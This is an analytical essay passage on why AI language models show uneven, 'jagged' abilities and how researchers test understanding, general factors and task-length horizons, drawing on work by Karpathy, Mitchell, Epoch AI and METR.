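A lack of automatic checks can't explain all the weak spots. A program can draw a clock face for any time of day and check the model's answer, so reading clocks is about as easy to practise as algebra. The car wash question has a definite answer too.

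### What developers choose to train on

In a spring 2026 talk, Karpathy widened his explanation, attributing jaggedness to a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care" (Sequoia Capital, *Andrej Karpathy*, 2026). Companies build practice tasks for work that customers will pay for, especially coding, and leave out many other tasks that would be just as easy to check.

Karpathy's example is chess, at which GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5. He said OpenAI had added a huge amount of chess data to the training text, though many people took the improvement as a sign of general progress. He was recalling something he had seen online, so the example is weak evidence by itself. The experiment by Huang and colleagues is better evidence because they chose how often each task appeared, and the models learned the more frequent tasks first.

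Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, gives a rough formula. (A language model wrote the summary, which he published after reading it.)

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

Because the factors multiply, models should show no spike in ability on a task where any one factor is close to zero. For example, answers to clock-reading questions are easy to verify, but the skill is worth little money, which would explain models' low scores.

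This explanation can account for almost any result afterwards. The factors have no units, and outsiders can't see what companies train on, so anyone can say that a company didn't care about a task its model fails. The explanation is easier to test when it predicts change. If a weakness is easy to check, it should disappear soon after developers decide that it matters. Karpathy thinks this has happened with counting the letters in "strawberry". He was still baffled that a model able to restructure 100,000 lines of code would recommend walking to the car wash.

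### How text and images reach the model

Before a language model receives text, software splits it into tokens and replaces each with a number. The model may therefore receive "strawberry" as two or three numbers, which don't show the word's letters. To count the *r*'s, it must have learned how those tokens are spelled.

Tokenization, a common explanation for miscounted letters, only partly accounts for them. McCoy and colleagues gave their models a spelling test and found that they could reliably spell their tokens. Tokenization also doesn't readily explain why the models found it so much harder to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first, since both tasks require spelling.

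*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test of six models. They were right 80.3 per cent of the time without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with a high reasoning setting. The two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. Reading text as tokens makes counting letters indirect, but a little extra computing is usually enough to overcome this. A model that reasons can write out a word letter by letter, so that each letter becomes a separate token, and then count them.

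Images are a harder case. In a common design, software divides a picture into small squares and converts each into a list of numbers. A 224-by-224-pixel picture cut into 16-by-16-pixel squares becomes 196 pieces. If the conversion loses the exact position of a clock's hour hand, later reasoning can't recover it. Such losses would help explain why extra reasoning did much less for images than for text in Humanity's First Exam.

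*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes a test with 85 questions on tasks such as counting tangled loops or separate regions. GPT-5.5 got 10.6 per cent right and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5 per cent, while three people averaged 96.1 per cent. None of the six models answered any of the questions about tangled loops correctly, and the people got them all right. There were only five questions of each kind, and newer models may do better, but chance can't account for a difference this large.

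The way software cuts up an image is probably only part of the cause. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) reports a study led by Biyu He of New York University that tested more than 200 neural networks on recognising objects. The networks did consistently worse than people when only an object's overall shape was visible, because they relied on local patterns in the image. This suggests that networks also learn to use different evidence than people do.

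### Weights that stay fixed

A model with fixed weights can't build up skill on the job. Developers could in principle keep training it as people use it, but work by Huang and colleagues suggests one reason this is difficult.

Learning about a particular client is a rare task in Huang and colleagues' sense, because it may come up once and then not again for weeks, while updates from other work continue. In one experiment, they kept the total number of examples of a task the same but spread them further apart, and the models learned the task less well as the gaps grew. In the simplified version, small models lost nearly everything between one example and the next, while large ones kept much more. These models were in their original training, not learning on the job, so the comparison is a guess. If it holds, larger models would find such learning easier but would still forget some of it.

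Fixed weights don't prevent a model from learning within a session. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes Julian Togelius and colleagues, who wrote that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it has not seen. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that this claim no longer holds for small games with clear goals. Open-ended games such as *Red Dead Redemption*, which the article also discusses, would be a harder test because it is less obvious what winning means.

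Fixed weights also explain little about failures on the short tasks, because a model can misread a clock in its first conversation, when it has no earlier conversations to forget.

### Bodies and childhoods

People draw on evolved perception and years of handling objects to answer even a simple written question. Moravec's paradox concerns the evolved perception. The experience with objects matters because writers leave out what their readers already know. For example, instructions for washing a car seldom mention that the car has to be there.

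On this account, models should be worst at things that everyone learns by doing and hardly anyone writes down. Housework and driving a car in real time fit this prediction well. Togelius and colleagues apply the same idea to games, where life experience helps people work out what a new game requires. Karpathy adds that models have had none of the survival pressure, curiosity or play that shape an animal.

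The lack of a body explains mistakes on the car wash question less well than one might expect. Tests by Wu and colleagues suggest that models usually have the everyday knowledge they need for such questions but fail to apply it. The lack of a body also cannot explain mistakes in spelling or arithmetic, which people learn at school. A better test of this explanation would be to train two similar models, one with a large amount of video and robot data, and compare their answers to everyday physical questions.

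### A theory of uneven training effort

In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) try to combine several of these causes in one mathematical theory. Each training step changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the penalty, which improves some abilities more than others. Shu and Wei define an ability's share of the training effort at each step as its share of the immediate improvement across all abilities.

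Their main theorem is that if training effort is spread unevenly across abilities, the gains must be uneven too. More exactly, the variance of the gains is at least a fixed multiple of the variance of the effort, minus an error that shrinks as the training steps get smaller. A second theorem is that because total effort is limited, giving more to one ability leaves less for the others, unless the abilities overlap enough for one to help another.

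The main theorem assumes that abilities change smoothly as the weights change and that, to a first approximation, no step makes any ability worse. It also assumes that the gain from a unit of effort stays between the same two limits for every ability.

Those assumptions are not quite enough to prove the theorem. Suppose training first spends three units of effort on ability A, gaining one point per unit, and then one unit on ability B, gaining three points. Both abilities gain three points despite the uneven effort. The assumptions allow this if the limits are one and three points per unit. The theorem holds if a unit of effort always produces the same gain, or if each ability's share of effort stays constant throughout training.

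Even then, because the theory measures effort by immediate improvement, the theorem nearly reduces to the claim that the abilities that improve most at each step end up having improved most. It also measures gains relative to the start of training rather than to human performance, so it can't show whether a profile is uneven by human standards.

Shu and Wei's theory predicts that uneven effort early in training will indicate later unevenness better than a model's size does. It also predicts that larger models trained for the same narrow objective will improve broadly but remain uneven, and that extra training objectives will revive neglected abilities. Shu and Wei report no experiments, but Huang and colleagues' results partly fit the last two predictions, since a larger model and more examples both helped with rare tasks.

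### What more computing power would fix

Developers can use more computing power to train larger models or to let a model reason for longer. Both help with rare tasks, and reasoning has nearly solved letter counting, but neither adds missing examples to the training data. A larger version of Bhatia's model, trained on the same million boards, would have the same number of easy starting boards to learn from.

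If developers have neglected a task that is easy to check, the existing method should work once they build exercises for it. For writing and advice, developers need better examples or a better way to judge the results. If the judge is poor, more computing power could make the results worse, because the model would get better at whatever the judge mistakenly rewards.

Improving a model's perception probably requires both finer image detail and changes to what the model learns from. Halving the width of the squares in the earlier example would give the model 784 pieces of the picture instead of 196, but would take more computation. And finer detail won't necessarily help if the model relies on the wrong features of an image.

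Learning on the job most clearly needs a different method, one that either updates the model's weights without losing older skills or keeps much better records outside them. Physical skills need data that text doesn't contain, and robots collect it slowly. A model can attempt an equation thousands of times in an hour, but somebody has to put the dirty plates back before a robot can try loading the dishwasher again. Simulation removes that delay, but it helps only as far as simulated plates behave like real ones.

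## Do the failures show that models lack understanding?

Some researchers argue that a model can write correctly about something without understanding it, and that its odd mistakes on easy questions show this lack of understanding, not just a need for more examples or sharper images. There is no agreed test for understanding, but in this debate the word mostly means grasping an idea well enough to apply it to unfamiliar cases.

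### Two wordings of the same question

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, makes this case in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). She asks why a model can answer a question perfectly in one wording but struggle with another wording that means the same thing to a person. Someone who understands the question should be able to answer either version, because the answer depends on what the words mean.

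One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, whatever their size. Subtracting the five small ones, a tempting mistake, gives 185. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with such details.

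Newer models handle small changes better, but even the five best models in Humanity's First Exam made at least one mistake in about one in seven families of similar questions.

Mitchell is equally doubtful about correct answers, because a score doesn't show how a system reached them. She describes a neural network that was very good at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. It relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, since rulers appeared more often in pictures of malignant lesions.

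She claims that whatever internal picture of the world models have is unlike a person's because they lack a body, curiosity and any concern about consequences, but she does not conclude that they understand nothing. Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning, whom she quotes, went further in 2022 and wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a model can't predict text well without learning about the world the text describes, but he also says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His two views are compatible if understanding comes in degrees.

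### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes models that pass the usual tests of a concept without having grasped it. The name comes from the Potemkin village, a row of housefronts with nothing behind them.

A teacher can detect a person's misunderstandings with a few exam questions because those misunderstandings tend to be consistent. For example, a student who thinks that a haiku's three lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get the definition wrong and will also write faulty haikus.

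In the formal version, *X* is the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation *f* marks each text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone set* *S* is a minimal set of texts for which

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

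A person who gets all the keystones right must therefore have the correct interpretation. A model might have an interpretation that no person would have, so it could agree with *f*\* on every keystone and still go wrong elsewhere. Exams written for people are valid for models only if models have no ways of misunderstanding that people lack.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. The researchers then measured how often each model made mistakes when using the concepts it had defined correctly.

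| Task | What the model had to do | Published rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generation | Write an example that meets extra conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | Change an example so that it fits, or stops fitting | 0.40 | 40% |

The published rate for classification is twice the share of wrong answers, so a model that guesses gets a rate of 1. In the best-known failure, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that the word didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues say no human would give this combination of answers.

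*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a correct definition doesn't guarantee understanding in people either. The critic regrets that no people took the test, but thinks they would probably have made fewer mistakes than the models. The critic also suspects that the doubling was meant to make the numbers bigger. The post halves all three rates to correct for this, but only the classification rate had been doubled.

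The results suggest that the three tasks measured more than understanding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when writing examples of psychological biases or editing texts to add or remove them. But when it had to classify whether people posting on Reddit showed a particular bias, it was wrong about 31 per cent of the time. The correct answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists, so a model that gave a different answer may have misunderstood the bias or just read an unclear post differently.

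Some of the game theory tasks were hard. One asked for a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. Many people who can define Pareto optimality would need paper and several attempts. Two of the models failed every generation task in game theory, but each model had at most nine such tasks.

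Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models were consistent. Each model wrote an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and in a separate query judged whether its own text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time. The rate was 1.5 per cent for o3-mini and 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, both of which reason before answering. This kind of incoherence is therefore not a fixed feature of language models. However, consistency does not guarantee correctness, since DeepSeek-R1 still failed 39 per cent of the generation tasks and 52 per cent of the editing tasks.

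### The argument in steps

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case against understanding is roughly this:

1. Anyone who understands a concept can use it in simple cases, whatever the wording.
2. Language models sometimes explain a concept correctly and then get a simple case wrong.
3. The test conditions did not cause those mistakes.
4. So the models do not understand the concept.

Understanding an idea can't require using it without ever making a mistake, because hardly anyone would meet that standard. A handful of striking failures therefore proves little about whether a model understands. Anyone who argues from such failures needs to show how often they happen and whether they follow a pattern.

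People make systematic mistakes too. In one well-known visual illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. People also tend to neglect base rates. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Many people think that someone who tests positive probably has the disease. But among 1,000 people, there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so someone who tests positive has about a 2 per cent chance of having the disease. This mistake shows a specific weakness in reasoning about probability, and nobody takes it as evidence that people don't understand what a disease is.

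Mancoridis and colleagues' possible answer is that human errors are predictable. Once a psychologist knows that someone neglects base rates, they can predict fairly well which other problems that person will get wrong. A model's errors seem harder to predict, though some follow patterns. Li and colleagues found that models tend to choose walking when the distance is short, even when the trip requires taking the car, and McCoy and colleagues found that models favour common text over rare text. These patterns differ from human ones, which supports the warning about using human exams. They also mean that researchers could write exams around the mistakes models make.

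Even where the argument succeeds, it applies only to the concept the model failed on. A model that can't keep to an ABAB rhyme scheme may have a poor grasp of rhyme, but that failure isn't evidence about its grasp of prices or gravity.

### Failures that come from the test

The third premise, that the test conditions didn't cause the mistakes, has drawn the most detailed replies. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does in a test. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim".

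Psychologists who study infants and animals have learned to allow for the possibility that a subject understands something but still fails a task. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when psychologists showed them one object resting on a surface and another floating in the air, they stared longer at the floating one, as if it surprised them. It seems they knew that things fall and lacked only control over their hands.

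A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't speak English, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. To avoid that obstacle, researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases, but his vocal tract couldn't explain why he never learned the language's grammar.

Firestone proposes giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, or choosing different tasks to suit each. For example, an image-recognition network that had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and couldn't answer "stripes", labelled a meaningless striped pattern "crossword puzzle". When people had to choose from a few of the same labels, they tended to agree with the network.

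He also gives an example of a difference he thinks is real. Networks of a common type learned to recognise ordinary objects but did little better than chance at judging whether two abstract shapes were the same. The researchers blamed the networks' design, in which information flows only forwards. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later found that networks might not need feedback connections for such visual reasoning. So a gap found in a fair test can still depend on the particular networks tested.

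The most common mismatch between tests of people and tests of language models is in instructions and practice. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people did better than models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got the sentences with no explanation of the task. Andrew Lampinen repeated the test in 2023, but gave the models a few worked examples first. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tried on people.

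A model can fail a test despite having the ability the test is meant to measure, because the test also requires something irrelevant to that ability. Millière and Rathkopf treat the assumption that failure always means a missing ability as one form of *anthropocentric bias*, their term for judging models by human standards without good reason. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing whether a model can tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Asking the model which sentence is better also tests whether it can talk about grammar. Comparing the probabilities it gives the two sentences avoids this, and models often did better that way.

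Too little computation can also hide an ability. One experimental model was given a sentence about someone who was making lamps from glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. The model had to fill in what was too big. After a few internal steps it favoured "jars", and after more steps, without any retraining, it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

Anyone can excuse any failure by saying that the model has the ability but didn't show it. This defence is worth taking seriously only if the person making it names the obstacle and predicts that the model will succeed without it, as Lampinen did.

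It isn't always clear whether an obstacle is separate from the ability being tested. Some models can solve puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which models did badly unless they could run code. Millière and Rathkopf think the counting could explain the worse results. One could equally say that keeping track of an unfamiliar order is part of solving the puzzle.

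Letting a model run code also changes what is being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a model plus its harness. That combination can have an ability that the model alone lacks. Someone deciding whether to use the agent needs to know what the combination can do, but judging what the model itself understands requires a test that separates the model's contribution from the harness's.

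### Successes that mean less for a model

The same caution applies when a model does well. A bar exam tests only part of what a lawyer does, but it is useful because people who can answer its questions usually have other skills that lawyers need. Mitchell points out that such exams rely on the unstated assumption that the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. A model may get a high score without having those other skills.

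Memorisation clearly inflated some early results. Mitchell notes that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Memorisation can't explain every result, though. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 did not exist before then, so no model could have memorised it.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) looked at the reasons behind correct answers. The researchers gave models 480 visual puzzles that are mostly easy for people. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The models also had to write down the rule, and the researchers judged whether it was the one the puzzle's designers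 intended.

When the puzzles were given as grids of numbers, each number standing for a colour, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6 per cent, slightly more than the 73 per cent that people solved from pictures. But about 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that worked for an unintended reason, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. This comparison is somewhat uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19 per cent of the rules people gave for correct answers. If all of those were unintended too, the human figure would be about a quarter.

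In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the colours that appeared least often and returned the one with the second-smallest code number, which happened to be right. But the code numbers are arbitrary, so swapping them could change Claude's answer without changing which colour was in the middle.

The pattern reversed when the models saw the puzzles as pictures. o3 solved only 29.2 per cent of them but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 5.8 per cent but stated the rule for 23.5 per cent. In these cases the models had often understood the puzzle but failed to produce the correct grid. The scores therefore overstated the models' understanding of puzzles given as numbers and understated it for puzzles given as pictures.

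Calling a rule "unintended" may seem unfair to the models. Millière and Rathkopf's second form of anthropocentric bias, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is denying that a model is competent merely because it reaches the answer differently from people. They compare a program that has stored a long list of sums with one that has learned a general method of addition unlike the one people use. The second program has real ability because its method works on any sum, while the first fails on sums it hasn't stored. By that standard, Claude's rule is poor because it depends on arbitrary code numbers, not because it is strange.

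People can also get too much credit. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against comparing machines with an inflated idea of what humans can do, a bias the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation". The car wash question is a mild case, since nearly three in ten people got it wrong although it had seemed like something anyone would get right.

### Whether one mind can be smarter than another

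If models succeed and fail in such different ways from people, it may make no sense to rank the two. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued this in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), before modern language models existed. He says that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but this doesn't rank it above or below us in intelligence. Kelly expected AI to be valuable because it would think differently from people.

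The invented AI profile from the start illustrates Kelly's point. The AI scored 95 for an essay, 85 for physics, 15 for counting and 5 for loading a dishwasher, while a typical adult scored 50 on each. With equal weights, both average 50. If the essay gets half the weight and the other three tasks share the rest equally, the AI scores 65. If the dishwasher gets half, it scores 35. The adult scores 50 in every case, so which of them is "smarter" depends on the weights.

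The weights stop mattering if one system is better at everything. Let *aᵢ* be the AI's score on ability *i* and *bᵢ* the person's. If *aᵢ* > *bᵢ* for every *i*, then

Σ *wᵢaᵢ* > Σ *wᵢbᵢ*

for any positive weights *wᵢ*. "Smarter" then has a clear meaning even though intelligence has many dimensions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is close to this. A reader's comment in Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly* quotes it against Kelly: an intellect that far exceeds the best human brains "in practically every field".

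Kelly predicted that "no one entity will do all we do better". He noted that two centuries of industry have produced machines that are faster, stronger and more precise than people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He thought that any design involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind can't outperform specialised ones at their own jobs.

That reasoning isn't enough to support Kelly's prediction. A system could be better than people at everything and still be worse than specialised machines at some tasks. A modern phone takes worse pictures than a professional camera but better ones than a 1990s pocket camera, and it is also a better calculator and map than people carried then. An AI system can also pass a chess position to a chess program. Kelly's prediction has held so far, since models are still worse than people at housework and at learning over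 months. But these are limits of current systems, and they don't follow from intelligence having many dimensions.

### Telling a missing ability from a lapse

Repeating a question is the easiest way to find out whether a failure was a lapse, but when there are few possible answers, a model can easily be right by chance. A model that guesses between "walk" and "drive" will be right half of the time, but it will get ten answers in a row right only about once in 1,024 attempts. When Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of their puzzles, a model's rules fell into the same category all three times for only a little over half of the puzzles. One run was therefore a poor guide to how a model would approach a particular puzzle, although the overall percentages were stable.

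A model that fails every time may still have the ability, because the same misleading wording could cause each failure. Researchers can reword the question by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the size of the kiwis, and check that the answer stays the same. They can also change the one detail that does matter, as Li and colleagues did with their pairs of everyday questions, and check that the answer changes. A model with a fixed habit can pass one of these checks but not both.

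Asking a model directly for the underlying fact, as Wu and colleagues did, also helps explain a failure. A model that can state the fact has failed to apply it, while one that can't state it however the question is worded probably lacks it.

Comparisons with people need matching instructions, examples and materials. Beger and colleagues gave people pictures and compared their results with those of models that mostly did better with numbers than with pictures. They acknowledge that people might use more unintended rules if they saw only numbers, and that nobody has tested this. A full comparison would test both people and models on the pictures and on the numbers.

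Researchers can sometimes look inside the model as well. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on small networks that learned clock arithmetic (on a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2). The networks first memorised the sums they practised on. They then developed a general method, but the memorised answers interfered with it, and the networks kept doing badly on new sums until those answers faded. Testing them on new sums during that period would have wrongly suggested that they had no general method.

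Evidence from inside a network also needs careful interpretation, because researchers can find information there that has little effect on the model's answers. To check whether the information affects an answer, they have to change the internal activity and see whether the answer changes. Companies keep the weights of most leading models private, so outside researchers do these tests mainly on smaller models that anyone can download.

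## Do abilities rise together, and are the gaps closing?

Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others. These correlations come from comparing models with one another, so they are compatible with a jagged profile, in which a single model is better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

### Three models and three tests

Suppose three models and a typical adult get these invented scores:

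| | Science questions | Coding problems | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Model C | 80 | 70 | 30 |
| Typical adult | 40 | 10 | 90 |

The models finish in the same order on every test, and one number for each model is enough to reproduce all nine of their scores. If that number, *g*, is −1 for model A, 0 for model B and 1 for model C, the science score is 60 + 20*g*, the coding score is 50 + 20*g* and the clock score is 20 + 10*g*. This is a perfect example of a *general factor*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Real scores never fit so neatly, so researchers use

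*xᵢⱼ* = μ*ⱼ* + λ*ⱼgᵢ* + *eᵢⱼ*,

where *xᵢⱼ* is model *i*'s score on test *j*, μ*ⱼ* is the models' average on that test, λ*ⱼ* is how strongly the test depends on the general factor, and *eᵢⱼ* is whatever is left over.

Model A matches the adult in science, scores 20 points higher in coding and 80 points lower at reading clocks, so its best and worst results relative to the adult are 100 points apart. Model C scores 40 points higher than the adult in science, 60 higher in coding and 60 lower at reading clocks, a range of 120 points. Model C is therefore more jagged than model A, even though it beats model A on every test and the general factor explains the models' scores perfectly.

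A factor analysis can't show how far models are behind people, because it uses only the differences between models. If all three models scored ten points lower on the clock test, the correlations would not change, although the models would be further behind people.

### What factor analyses have found

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, whereas people's scores on different mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. One general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation among the models, compared with 40 to 50 per cent among people.

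Some of that difference comes from the tests. Nine of the 12 came from the same collection of multiple-choice questions, and none measured spatial ability, a standard part of human intelligence testing. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this narrow range may have inflated the general factor. Many of the tests were also very long, which reduces the effect of chance and so raises correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people.

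Larger models had higher general scores, which rose steeply with size up to about 10 billion parameters but only gradually beyond 30 billion. A second, smaller factor for knowledge and reading had essentially no relation to size above 45 billion parameters.

Yangjun Ruan and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They found that a few dimensions captured most of the differences among about 100 public models, and model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned training computation into ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported a single factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks.

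*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, rather than a single factor. Comprehension still correlated moderately with the other two.

Some of the correlation results from progress over time. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a data set that spans several years will show high correlations. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured this effect using 19 models and five benchmarks. The *first principal component*, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. After he removed each benchmark's average improvement over time, it still accounted for 77 per cent, so most of the general factor remained.

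Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since models that reason at length arrived. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those from September 2024 onwards. But the later group contained only four models, and with so few, the first component would capture about 60 per cent by chance even if the four tests were unrelated. Krakauer accepts that the samples are too small for firm conclusions.

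### Epoch's index and what it leaves out

Epoch AI compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a science test nearly as well as another science test would.

Because the rankings agree so well, Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that took several benchmarks, and gives more weight to success on harder ones. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A specialised model can have a low index even if it excels in its own field. Since the scale has no human reference point, a ten-point rise doesn't show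 whether a model has come closer to people on its weakest ability.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at what remains after the first component, which captured about half of the variation in these data. The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at computer use and long tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

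Epoch offers two possible explanations for the general dimension, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want them all and developers work on them all.

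The post treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on coding and long tasks had not made Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so that weakness didn't last. This fits both explanations, since Anthropic may have worked on mathematics separately, or general progress may have improved Claude's mathematics too.

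The two explanations lead to different expectations about the gaps. If abilities are separate, a weakness that no developer works on could last for years while the index keeps rising. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that their training didn't cover, to see whether the results still follow general capability. This is difficult for outsiders, who don't know what was in the training data.

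### Task lengths in different fields

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50 per cent time horizon* as the length of task at which it has an even chance of success. Length here means how long a human expert takes, not how long the model takes. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is

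*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(β log₂(*t*/*h*))),

where *h* is the horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For METR's software tasks β averages roughly 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a horizon of ten hours would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about two hours.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this method to other fields, mostly by reanalysing published benchmark scores:

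| Field | Horizon in early 2025 | Time taken to double |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |

METR found no field in which progress was clearly slowing down. A fifty-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so with a doubling every four months, computer use was about two years behind software. If both keep doubling at that rate, computer use will stay two years behind and software horizons will stay fifty times longer, but both will eventually pass any fixed standard, such as a full day of human work. Driving improved more slowly. Its horizon only doubles in 20 months, while one that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in that time.

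The estimates are rough, especially for computer use. For one of the two benchmarks in that field, the developers attributed 75 per cent of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so this one weakness may have hidden broader ability. METR also warns that benchmarks are often cheap to run and easy to score, which makes them easier to improve on than real work. Its comparison included very few fields in which models are weak, and barely covered the main skills of managers and nurses.

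METR's estimates of software horizons rose from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The last estimate has a wide range, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR later warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

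On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

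The update also included tasks that depend on judgement, on which the models did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These are only two tasks, but they fit Karpathy's argument that models improve fastest where a program can check the answer.

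### Success on real research tasks

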